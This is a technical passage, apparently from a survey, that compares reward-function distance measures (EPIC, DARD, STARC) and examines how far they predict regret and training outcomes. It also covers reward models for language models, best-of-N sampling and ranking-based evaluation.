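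SRRD lost in five of the 28 combinations, all involving inferred rewards. It lost three times to DARD and twice to EPIC, by at most 1.1 percentage points. Its average lead over EPIC was 5.5 points on rewards that weren't inferred and 3.2 points on inferred ones. Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest that inferred rewards may differ in ways other than potential shaping, and SRRD isn't designed to remove those other differences.

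They report that SRRD significantly outperformed EPIC in 22 combinations and DARD in 24. The significance tests treat 200 repeated trials as independent. The trials on the hospital data reuse the same 409 patients, so the tests probably overstate the certainty of those results.

### The cost of the extra terms

EPIC can calculate its average over the whole sample once and reuse it for every transition. DARD and SRRD average over pairs of states that change with each transition, so they have to recalculate these averages each time. With N transitions to compare and M state-action pairs for the averages, computation grows in proportion to the larger of N × M and M² for EPIC, and to N × M² for DARD and SRRD.

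With 100 of each, EPIC needs roughly 10,000 reward values and SRRD a million, which is still easy to compute. With 32,768 of each, the larger setting in Gleave and colleagues' work, EPIC needs about a billion and SRRD could need up to 35 trillion. Evaluators can use smaller samples, and researchers do this even with EPIC. For example, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares rewards on 1,024 transitions from a competent policy, with 128 samples for the canonical form. The number of reward values DARD needs also depends on how many actions it averages over. In Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues used 64 actions and 100,000 transitions, which requires about 400 million reward values for the last term alone.

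## STARC metrics and guarantees about regret

EPIC, DARD and SRRD all ignore potential shaping and scale, but next-state redistribution can still change all three distances, even though it doesn't change the ranking of policies. The 2022 workshop paper *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances* criticised EPIC and DARD for covering only some of the harmless changes to a reward, and defined a general class of distances that includes EPIC as a special case. Skalse and colleagues instead began by specifying what a distance should guarantee about regret, then constructed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that meets this requirement.

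### Soundness and completeness

Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the inferred one, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under each. Suppose an agent replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that is at least as good under R₂. Its loss of true return, as a share of the achievable range, is

(J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂)) / (max J₁ − min J₁)

The worst-case regret is the largest value of this fraction over all such pairs of policies. A distance d is sound if some constant U satisfies, for all pairs of rewards,

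worst-case regret ≤ U × d(R₁, R₂)

It is complete if some positive constant L satisfies, for all pairs of rewards,

worst-case regret ≥ L × d(R₁, R₂)

A small value of a sound distance rules out a large loss, and a large value of a complete distance means that a substantial loss is possible. The formal definitions multiply by the range of returns instead of dividing by it, because the range can be zero. Completeness also requires a distance of 0 between any two rewards that each make all policies equally good.

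Worst-case regret is stricter than the earlier normalised regret, which compares only the best policy for each reward. In the two-cell world, an agent that fully optimises the staying reward never moves, and its normalised regret is 0.5. But "go to B and remain there" and "go to A and remain there" both earn 1.5 under the staying reward, and they are the best and worst policies under the true reward. An agent could therefore switch from the best to the worst without earning less staying reward, so the worst-case regret is 1.

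The stricter version makes sense if training might stop at any point. It is arguably too strict for an agent that always finds the best policy, since that agent would never move rather than follow either of those policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

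To calculate a STARC metric, an evaluator converts each reward to a canonical form, divides each form by its size, and measures the distance between the results.

The canonical form must be a linear function of the reward and may differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. Two rewards must have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only in those ways. The most practical choice is value-adjusted levelling (VAL):

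C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, X) − V^π(s) + γV^π(X)]

Here X is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and V^π is the value function of a fixed policy π under R. The evaluator can choose any policy but must use the same one for every reward. Shaping lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), so the potential cancels, and averaging over X removes the effect of redistribution.

In the two-cell world, let π be the policy that picks "stay" or "switch" at random. Under the shaped copy, π has value 1 in A and −3 in B.

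| Transition | Shaped copy | −V(s) | γV(s′) | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 3 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| B to A | −4 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B to B | −1 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Under the true reward, the random policy has a value of 1 in both cells. The canonical form is again −0.5 for arriving in A and 0.5 for arriving in B, so the distance between the two is 0. The canonical form of the near miss is 0.05 for arriving in A and −0.05 for arriving in B.

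The second step divides each canonical form by its L2 norm over the four possible transitions. The true reward's canonical form has a norm of 1, so it stays the same. The near miss has a norm of 0.1, and dividing by that gives 0.5 and −0.5. It now differs from the true reward by 1 on each of the four transitions, so the L2 distance is √4 = 2. This is the largest possible distance, because both normalised forms have a norm of 1.

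| Inferred reward | STARC distance | Regret of its best policy | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 1, −2, 1 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Staying reward | 1.41 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Near miss | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The reward in the second row leads a perfect optimiser to the right policy. Its worst-case regret comes from how it ranks other policies. An agent that tosses a weighted coin at the start, choosing "go to B and remain there" 45% of the time and "always switch" otherwise, has a true return of 1.45. Under the inferred reward, this agent scores no higher than "go to A and remain there", which has a true return of 0.

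All four distances are exactly twice the EPIC distances. An agent that picks actions at random in this world lands in either cell with equal probability, and EPIC's formula uses the same probabilities, so VAL and EPIC give the same canonical forms. They differ when the environment has random or impossible moves.

The evaluator can also choose the smallest reward that differs from R only by shaping and redistribution. For the L2 norm, this minimal form is unique and can be found by orthogonal projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point onto a plane. The minimal form of the true reward is −0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.6, with a norm of 0.89 instead of 1. Under the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values, a reward can have several equally small forms, as Skalse (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The minimal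 form is convenient in proofs, but Skalse and colleagues found that it required too much computation even for their experiments with 32 states.

The other two steps are also flexible. The size can be any norm, or the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. The final distance can be any norm, or the angle between the two canonical forms.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

We can represent the discounted transition counts that determine a policy's return as a point in space, and the reward as an arrow. The policies with the highest return are those whose points lie farthest in the arrow's direction.

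In a finite world, the points for all policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. In the two-cell world, the polytope is a quadrilateral whose corners are the four policies that never randomise, with "go to B and remain there" opposite "go to A and remain there".

Shaping and redistribution add a component to the reward vector that is perpendicular to the polytope. This shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it can't affect the ranking. Scaling changes the vector's length but not its direction. The ranking therefore depends only on the direction of the vector's component parallel to the polytope. In the two-cell world, that direction is a single angle.

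Most of a reward function is irrelevant in this sense. With 32 states and 4 actions, a reward has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 entries, but the polytope has only 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions. The other 4,000 dimensions correspond to shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between the two rewards' projections onto the polytope's dimensions.

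The proof of soundness starts from the fact that if two normalised rewards differ by at most d on every transition, no policy's return can differ between them by more than d/(1 − γ). Switching to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high therefore loses at most 2d/(1 − γ) in normalised true return. The proof then converts this loss back to the original scale. This works because the canonical form contains nothing irrelevant, so its size can't be large unless the range of returns is large too.

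For one choice of metric, the constant is simple. If the evaluator normalises by the range of returns and measures the largest pointwise difference, these steps give

worst-case regret ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × distance

In the two-cell world, the near miss is at a distance of 0.5 by this measure, and the bound is 2. The actual worst-case regret is 1, the maximum possible, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.25. It is still much tighter than EPIC's bound in the same world, which was 181 times the distance. However, to calculate the range, the evaluator has to find the best and worst policies for each reward.

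Completeness follows from the shape of the polytope. We can draw a small circle inside the quadrilateral and pick a diameter along which the inferred return doesn't change. If the two shadows point in different directions, the true return does change along this diameter, and it changes more as the angle between them grows. The policies at the two ends then have the same inferred return but different true returns, so an agent may move from the better policy to the worse one.

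However, the argument gives no useful constant when the polytope is very thin. For example, an agent might be able to enter a room only through a door that opens once in a million tries. Two rewards that assign different values to what is in the room can be far apart by an unweighted STARC metric, even though the possible loss is tiny. Completeness still holds, but only with a very small L.

### What the uniqueness result promises

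Suppose two distances d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete. Then L₁d₁ is at most the worst-case regret, which is at most U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping the two distances in this argument bounds d₂ by a multiple of d₁. The distances are therefore bilipschitz equivalent, meaning that each lies between two fixed positive multiples of the other.

All STARC metrics are therefore equivalent in this sense, as is any future distance with both properties. In a 2025 blog post about STARC, Skalse concludes that nobody can improve on these metrics without giving up some of their desirable properties.

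The result guarantees that equivalent distances are zero for the same pairs of rewards, and that if one shrinks towards zero, so does the other. But it doesn't guarantee that they rank candidates in the same order. If the multiples are 1 and 10, one candidate can be closer to the truth than a second candidate by one metric and several times farther away by the other. The multiples also depend on the environment. For the reward 0.9, 1, −2, 1, replacing VAL with the minimal form changes the distance only from 1.01 to 1.05, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the difference stays that small in larger environments.

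### Where EPIC and DARD fall short

EPIC's lack of soundness is easiest to see in the version of the two-cell world where "switch" fails half the time. The two rewards below are the true reward and its negative, with the same redistribution term added to each. This term adds 10 for a failed attempt to leave A and subtracts 10 for a successful one.

| Transition | Redistributed true reward | Redistributed negative |
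|---|---|---|
| Tries to leave A and fails | 10 | 10 |
| Tries to leave A and succeeds | −9 | −11 |
| Any other arrival in A | 0 | 0 |
| Any other arrival in B | 1 | −1 |

These rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so the worst-case regret is 1, but with uniform distributions their EPIC distance is only 0.087. If we replace the 10 in the shared term with 100, the distance falls to 0.0087 and the regret stays at 1. The STARC distance is 2 in both cases, because VAL's averaging removes the shared term.

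This doesn't contradict the regret theorem for EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues proved for optimal policies and Skalse and colleagues extended to all pairs of policies. The bound multiplies the distance by the size of the true reward, including any irrelevant part. In this example, the size grows as fast as the distance shrinks, so their product stays at about 0.4. Skalse and colleagues argue that a user cares about the loss relative to what the agent could have earned. The size of the true reward is a poor guide to what the agent could have earned when most of that reward cancels out.

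EPIC isn't complete either. In the same world, the redistributed true reward has an EPIC distance of 0.84 from the true reward, although the two rank all policies in the same order.

EPIC has a good defence on this point, because Gleave and colleagues designed it for unknown transitions. A distance that ignores the transitions has to give the same value in every environment. With the faulty switch, the redistributed reward causes no regret, so completeness requires a distance of 0. With a working switch, the same reward makes an agent in A stay there, so soundness requires a distance above 0, and no single value can meet both requirements. An evaluator who wants protection in unknown environments therefore has to accept false alarms when the environment is known.

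But EPIC can also assign a large distance to two rewards that rank policies the same way in every environment. Suppose one reward gives 1 for choosing "stay" in A and arriving in A, and 0.1 for choosing "stay" in A and arriving in B. Another reward swaps these two numbers, and both give 0 for everything else. Whatever the transitions are, each reward gives a fixed positive amount on average for choosing "stay" in A. The two rewards therefore always rank policies the same way, but their EPIC distance in the two-cell world is 0.74, slightly more than for two unrelated rewards.

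The same defence doesn't apply to DARD, because DARD does take the transitions into account. Skalse and colleagues give a counterexample with three states in a ring, where both actions always move the agent to the next state. They compare two rewards that are both 0 on every possible transition. On impossible transitions, one reward gives 1 for the first action and the other gives 1 for the second. Every policy earns 0 under both rewards, so a complete distance between them would be 0. With γ = 0.9 and uniform weight on all triples, the DARD distance is 0.998, almost the maximum.

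The example works only if the comparison includes impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues used recordings of agents, which contain only transitions that occurred. On those transitions, both canonical forms in the example are 0, so their correlation is undefined.

A more general criticism is that DARD's canonical form isn't always a shaped version of the original reward, because its last term depends jointly on the current and next states, while a potential depends on only one state. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward and its DARD form might therefore rank policies differently, and that Wulfe and colleagues don't prove a regret bound. The trick with the faulty switch also works against DARD. DARD doesn't remove the shared redistribution term, so the distance between two opposite rewards shrinks as that term grows.

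### Tests in random environments

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures in random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. In each environment they generated 16 pairs of random rewards. They moved from one reward of each pair to the other in 16 equal steps and compared the starting reward with the result of each step, because two random rewards are almost always nearly unrelated. This gave 49,152 comparisons in all.

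For each pair of rewards, they calculated normalised regret with each reward treated as the true one, averaged the two values, and correlated the average with each measure. The table shows the correlations for different canonical forms. "VAL without averaging" removes shaping but not redistribution, so it doesn't give a STARC metric. The last column uses whichever norms worked best for each form, including norms that weight transitions by their probability.

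| Canonical form | L2 norms | L1 norms | Best norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

With the same norms, VAL beat EPIC in 40 of 42 combinations. Its advantage was much smaller when each method used its best norms, and a measure outside the STARC family scored highest. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting transitions by probability has some of the same effect as removing redistribution, since it gives impossible transitions no weight.

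Normalisation mattered even more than canonicalisation in this experiment. The raw L2 distance between rewards had a correlation of 0.304 with regret, while VAL without normalisation had a correlation of only 0.146.

The choice of norms also made a large difference within the STARC family. Correlations for VAL ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, although all these metrics are bilipschitz equivalent. Some predicted regret worse than ordinary EPIC.

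These numbers have three limitations. The 49,152 comparisons come from 3,072 random pairs in 192 environments, so they are far from independent. The experiment measured regret only for optimal policies, so it doesn't test the worst-case guarantee directly. The random rewards also had independent noise on every triple of state, action and next state, though only about one triple in six was realistically possible. This is hard for EPIC, which gave all triples equal weight. EPIC would have far less trouble with a learned reward that ignores the next state.

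### Estimating the distance in a larger task

To compute VAL, the evaluator picks one policy, such as acting at random, and trains a neural network to estimate that policy's value under each reward. This takes less computation than training an agent because it doesn't require a search for good policies. It needs only samples of what follows each action, not a formula for the transitions, but a fixed table of recorded transitions may not contain enough of those samples.

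Estimation errors can be large. Skalse and colleagues tried VAL with L2 norms on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions, comparing the true reward with four others.

| Reward | Estimated distance | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped version of the true reward | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 | small |
| Random | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
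| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, which Skalse and colleagues say is what matters for ranking rewards. They attribute the inflated distances to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute values. But this doesn't explain why the distance for the negative reward is too small. Independent noise in the two canonical forms would explain both errors, because it weakens any correlation and so moves every distance towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. The estimate of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of 0.60, while the true correlation is 1.

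An evaluator who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell from 0.90 that the shaped reward was equivalent to the true one. A regret bound helps little here either, because it applies to the real distance, not the estimate. The experiment also didn't test STARC's main advantage over EPIC, because none of the four rewards differed from the true one only on impossible transitions.

The guarantees do not cover continuous tasks. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions so that all norms are equivalent up to constant factors. With infinitely many states, not all norms are equivalent, and the constants U and L might not exist. Skalse and colleagues list an extension to continuous environments as future work.

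### How wrong assumptions distort an inferred reward

STARC metrics have so far been most useful in theoretical work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses one to study what happens when an analyst has unlimited data but makes a wrong assumption about the demonstrator. The metric puts two reward functions in minimal canonical form, divides each by its L2 norm, and takes half the L2 distance between the results. The value is 0 when the two reward functions order policies the same way and 1 when they order them in opposite ways.

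EPIC would not help with this question. Redistribution alone can turn any reward into two versions whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. Under the standard models, a demonstrator behaves identically for both versions, so the EPIC distance could indicate a huge error even if all the analyst's assumptions were right. The STARC distance would be 0 in that case, provided that the demonstrator makes mistakes according to one of the two standard models.

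For a perfectly optimal demonstrator, there is no such guarantee even with correct assumptions, because rewards with the same best policy can rank the other policies differently. For models in which the demonstrator makes mistakes, the results depend heavily on which assumption is wrong.

| What the analyst gets wrong | Distance that the theory can guarantee |
|---|---|
| How reliably the demonstrator picks the better action | 0 |
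| The discount factor, by any amount | Nothing below 0.5 |
| The transition function, by any amount | Nothing below 0.5 |
| The observed policy, by any amount | Nothing below 1 |

Under the paper's formula, a distance of 0.5 between two rewards corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, or a correlation of 0.5. The paper describes such rewards as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated, but orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 is still a serious error, though not quite as bad as the description suggests.

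A wrong reliability parameter β does no harm because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward. A demonstrator with β = 2 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 whose rewards are twice as large.

A wrong discount factor is harmful because shaping depends on γ. As the shaped copy showed, a shaping term that is harmless at one discount factor can change the best policy at another. This can happen even when the two discount factors are almost equal, if the potential is large enough. A very large shaping term can dominate the rest of the reward, so two rewards that produce the same behaviour at one discount factor can have almost opposite policy orderings at another, which puts the distance between them close to 1. By the triangle inequality, no inferred reward can then be much closer than 0.5 to both, which explains the 0.5 in the table.

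Redistribution causes the same problem when the transitions are wrong. In the paper's example, an agent moves on a grid whose edges wrap round. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward could give 1 for all three moves, while another could give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, and if both have their signs reversed for moves to the left, no behaviour on the slippery grid can distinguish them. But if the agent never slips, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

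The result about the observed policy holds because small rewards produce almost random behaviour. If we divide the true reward in the two-cell world by 1,000, a demonstrator with β = 1 switches out of A 50.025% of the time, compared with 49.975% under the negative of that reward. An analyst would need millions of observations to tell these demonstrators apart, yet their rewards are at the maximum distance. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't help, because a large shaping term can account for that size while the part that affects behaviour stays tiny.

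Skalse and Abate conclude that we should be cautious about using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what people want, because no model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right.

These are worst-case results, however, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. In the two-cell world, changing γ from 0.5 to 0.5025 altered the best policy only when the potential in B reached 400. Many learning methods penalise large rewards or build the reward from a few features, so they would be unlikely to return a reward with such a large potential. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the allowed rewards might avoid some of the negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. For example, if rewards can depend only on the current state, shaping and redistribution are often impossible. The worst-case theorems don't establish how large the error would typically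 be under such limits.

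## Does a small distance predict good behaviour after training?

The regret bounds for EPIC and STARC describe what a perfect or worst-case optimiser might do. In practice, researchers train an agent for a limited time and judge it by the task's score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found almost no link between that score and EPIC distance. It studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as a short program, trains an agent on it, and revises the program based on the results. Each task also had a reference reward that was hidden from the language model.

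The researchers ran four such systems on ten robot-arm tasks (MT10) and four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each system had five rounds to improve its reward and made ten independent attempts at every task. After each round, the researchers measured the EPIC distance between the best reward written so far in that round and the reference reward. They used 1,024 transitions from a policy already good at the task, and 128 samples to canonicalise the rewards. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the distances and the agents' scores.

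| | MT10 | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the written rewards | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Typical distance of random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Rank correlation between distance and score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

If closer rewards produced better agents, the correlation would be clearly negative. On individual tasks, it ranged from about −0.4 to 0.4. The rewards also didn't move towards the reference as the systems revised them. On MT10, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in only 1 of 40 combinations of system and task, and it rose in 10.

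### Why the correlation might be near zero

One reason is that the comparison leaves out most of the bad rewards. In an example from the paper, a system wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. An agent trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while one trained on the worst never succeeded. The comparison included only the best reward from each round, so it didn't test whether EPIC could distinguish that reward from the failures. On six of the ten MT10 tasks, the systems also came close to the maximum score, so their ranking depends mostly on luck.

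The transitions used to compute the distance also had narrow coverage, because they came from a competent policy. Such a policy moves the robot arm straight to the button, so the transitions include little of the flailing an untrained arm does. Yet the reward an untrained arm gets while flailing determines whether it ever finds the button. The Mirage reward had a small distance because of the same gap in coverage.

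Estimation noise is a weaker explanation. With 1,024 independent transitions, the sampling error on a distance of 0.2 would be only about 0.006. The real error is larger because successive steps of one recording resemble each other and 128 samples is a small number for canonicalisation. Noise could still hide the ranking of rewards that are nearly the same distance from the reference.

A more serious problem is that the score isn't the return under the reference reward. On MT10, the reference reward gives up to 10 points at every step for reaching, grasping and placing, but the score is the share of episodes in which the robot succeeds on at least one step. A robot that presses the button once and then moves away gets full credit for that episode, whatever its return. In the simulated running tasks, the score is the distance covered, while the reference reward also penalizes effort. EPIC's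 theorem concerns regret under the reference reward, so it doesn't predict either score.

Finally, quite different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. In the two-cell world, the reward 0.9, 1, −2, 1 has an EPIC distance of 0.5 from the true reward, but its best policy is also optimal under the true reward.

The result is therefore good evidence against using EPIC, measured this way, to choose among rewards that are already decent, but not evidence that a large distance is harmless. It also fits the PointMaze results, where EPIC separated good rewards from very bad ones but predicted little within each group.

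A small distance from the reference helps only if the reference captures what the designer wants. The same paper also covers two tasks in which a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reference reward, but two of the paper's authors judged all nine unnatural. A hand-written policy that hops along facing backwards earned a comparable amount. An inferred reward at distance zero from that reference would have the same fault.

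### How a small average error allows a large regret

Coverage deserves a closer look, because theory shows exactly how much it matters. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study a language model that answers a prompt, with a learned reward r̂ standing in for the true reward r*. They measure the error on answers from the original model, called the base policy:

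ε² = E over base answers of (r̂(y) − r*(y))²

They measure how far another policy π strays from the base policy with a coverage coefficient:

C(π) = E over π's answers of [π(y)/π_base(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that π gives answer y. The coefficient C is 1 if π is the base policy and large if π favours answers that the base policy rarely gives. It plays the same role as K in EPIC's regret bound, except that C is an average ratio of two probabilities and K is the largest ratio.

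By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's expected reward under r̂ differs from its expected reward under the true reward function by at most √(C(π)ε²). If the best policy under the true reward function and the policy chosen for r̂ both have a coefficient of at most C, the regret is at most 2√(Cε²). With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.2. A low average error is enough to keep regret low in this case because optimisation doesn't take the agent far from the data.

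Better algorithms can't remove the dependence on C. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing answers, and any achievable C of at least 16, there are rewards for which the method falls short of some policy with that coverage by at least

¼√(Cε²)

With the same numbers, this is 0.025.

When C is large, a single error in the learned reward can lead to a bad policy even if ε is small. Suppose a chatbot's answers are worth between 0 and 0.9, and the learned reward is correct for all of them except one worthless answer, which it scores at 1. Before training, the chatbot gives that answer once in 10,000 tries, so ε² is 0.0001 and the root-mean-square error is 0.01. A policy that fully optimises the learned reward gives the worthless answer every time and loses 0.9 compared with the best answer. Its coverage coefficient C is 10,000, so √(Cε²) = √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, which is the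 amount by which the learned reward overrates the answer.

The same error can spoil best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest learned reward. The worthless answer turns up about 0.1% of the time when N = 10 and 63% of the time when N = 10,000, and whenever it turns up, the user gets it. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can get worse once N is large enough, and observed this on school mathematics problems, where accuracy first rose with N and then fell. They also give an algorithm that stops increasing the learned reward past a chosen point, so its performance doesn't decline as N grows.

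*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies tasks with many steps and defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes while cars drive normally. When an agent optimised the proxy, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under the base policy. The same happened in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in training a language model.

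They propose penalising the trained policy for visiting different states and actions than the base policy does. They recommend using the χ² divergence as the penalty, which is C − 1 calculated from visits instead of answers. They prove that the penalised objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a more strongly correlated proxy needs a smaller penalty. An evaluator who reports a correlation on recorded data should therefore also report how far the trained agent's behaviour will be allowed to differ from the recorded behaviour.

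### Why equivalent rewards can train differently

The reward-design researchers used a modest training algorithm on the robot-arm tasks because, they explain, a stronger one solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward. Their scores therefore depend partly on how easy each reward is to learn from, which the distances in earlier sections are designed not to measure.

In the corridor example, a shaped reward was much easier to learn from than an equivalent sparse one, even though the EPIC and STARC distances between the two are 0. Yu and colleagues note that designers often replace a reward given only at the goal with the negative distance to the goal. This new reward also guides the agent along the way, but unlike shaping, it can change which policy is best.

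Scale also matters to some learners. Policy-gradient methods, which train most language models, raise the probability of answers that earn more than average. In the simplest version, each answer has its own adjustable score, and these scores determine the probabilities. The score of answer y then grows at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Making every reward ten times smaller doesn't change the ranking of policies, but every score changes ten times more slowly at first. Trainers can fix this by rescaling the rewards.

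*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a less obvious problem caused by the factor π(y). Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The mediocre answer's score initially grows 89 times as fast as the best answer's, because the model gives it 100 times as often. The model learns to give the mediocre answer almost every time, and then improves extremely slowly because it rarely tries anything else.

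If a faulty reward also gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer is above average, so training moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Training can therefore benefit from an error that changes the policy ordering, even though a change that preserves the ordering can slow it down.

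They tested a practical version by training a small language model to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a full point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier, the model could get stuck following only that one under the half-point reward, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. Sparse rewards aren't always better, because for some other pairs of instructions the half-point reward worked and the all-or-nothing one failed.

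### Comparing rankings of trajectories

EPIC and STARC need a true reward to compare with. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, need only a person's ranking of some trajectories, or of gambles between trajectories. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares that ranking with the one given by expected return under the reward:

coefficient = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

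P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The formula is called Kendall's tau-b, and its value ranges from −1 to 1.

In a driving example, a reward function gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky trip with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. If so, the two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a Kendall rank correlation of (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

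The number doesn't measure how much the disagreement matters. The reward above still ranks the safe trip first, so a car that can drive safely will do so. A reward that swaps the ranks of the safe trip and staying parked also gets 0.67, but a car trained on it will stay parked.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged if and only if the two items in every compared pair have the same distribution of starting states. The earlier example did not meet this condition, because the two trajectories started in different cells, and the shaped copy reversed their ranking.

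They then tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners chose one from each pair of reward functions for a four-by-four grid in which an agent must find food and water. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen function did better than agents trained on the other one.

| Information provided | Correct choices | Mental workload (1 to 7) |
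|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

This is direct evidence that comparing rankings can predict the result of training, and the researchers checked it with three learning algorithms and many settings. But it comes from one tiny world. The "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the task's own score, so it contained no human mistakes, and the researchers didn't count the time a real expert would need to produce it. In a larger task, 12 trajectories could easily miss the behaviour that the reward wrongly favours.

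Choosing between two finished rewards is also easier than writing one. In the follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), practitioners tuned rewards by hand. Those who could see the coefficient produced agents with higher success rates and reported a 30% lower workload, but they still tried about 40 versions of the reward.

### Reward models for language models

Rankings are also the usual way to judge reward models for chatbots. Developers typically train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry formula that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out. The probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x is

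exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Adding any function f(x) of the prompt alone to the reward multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so it cancels. Scores of 3 and 2 imply that 73% of people prefer the first answer, and so do scores of 103 and 102, so both pairs fit the training data equally well. If an answer to one prompt scores 102 and an answer to another scores 3, the first answer isn't necessarily better.

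This freedom is potential shaping again. The prompt is the starting state and the answer ends the episode, so shaping subtracts a term that depends only on the prompt, which the chatbot doesn't choose. Some common training methods compare each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so this term doesn't affect them. But it can distort an evaluation that pools scores from many prompts. Two reward models could rank every pair of answers to the same prompt identically and still have a correlation near 0, while two that disagree on every pair could have a high correlation because they share a prompt term.

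Evaluators avoid the problem by measuring ranking accuracy, the share of prompts for which a reward model gives the better answer a higher score. In RewardBench 2, the model must pick the one good answer from four for most of the 1,865 prompts, so random guessing gets about 25%.

### Does ranking accuracy predict the trained model's quality?

The answer depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the test results was 0.87. A strong correlation makes sense because this method, called best-of-N sampling, uses only the ranking of answers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N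 sampling.

In training, by contrast, benchmark scores were only a rough guide to results. Malik and colleagues also trained a language model with each of 17 reward models, using a standard policy-gradient method. Very low scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Results were much worse when the reward model had been built from a different model than the one being trained, even if its score was among the highest. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation between scores on the first RewardBench and training results among the top reward models.

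Razin and colleagues offer an explanation based on reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores vary across the answers a language model is likely to give. Squeezing the scores together preserves their ranking but gives the learner almost no signal to learn from. They prove that the time needed for a fixed improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold.

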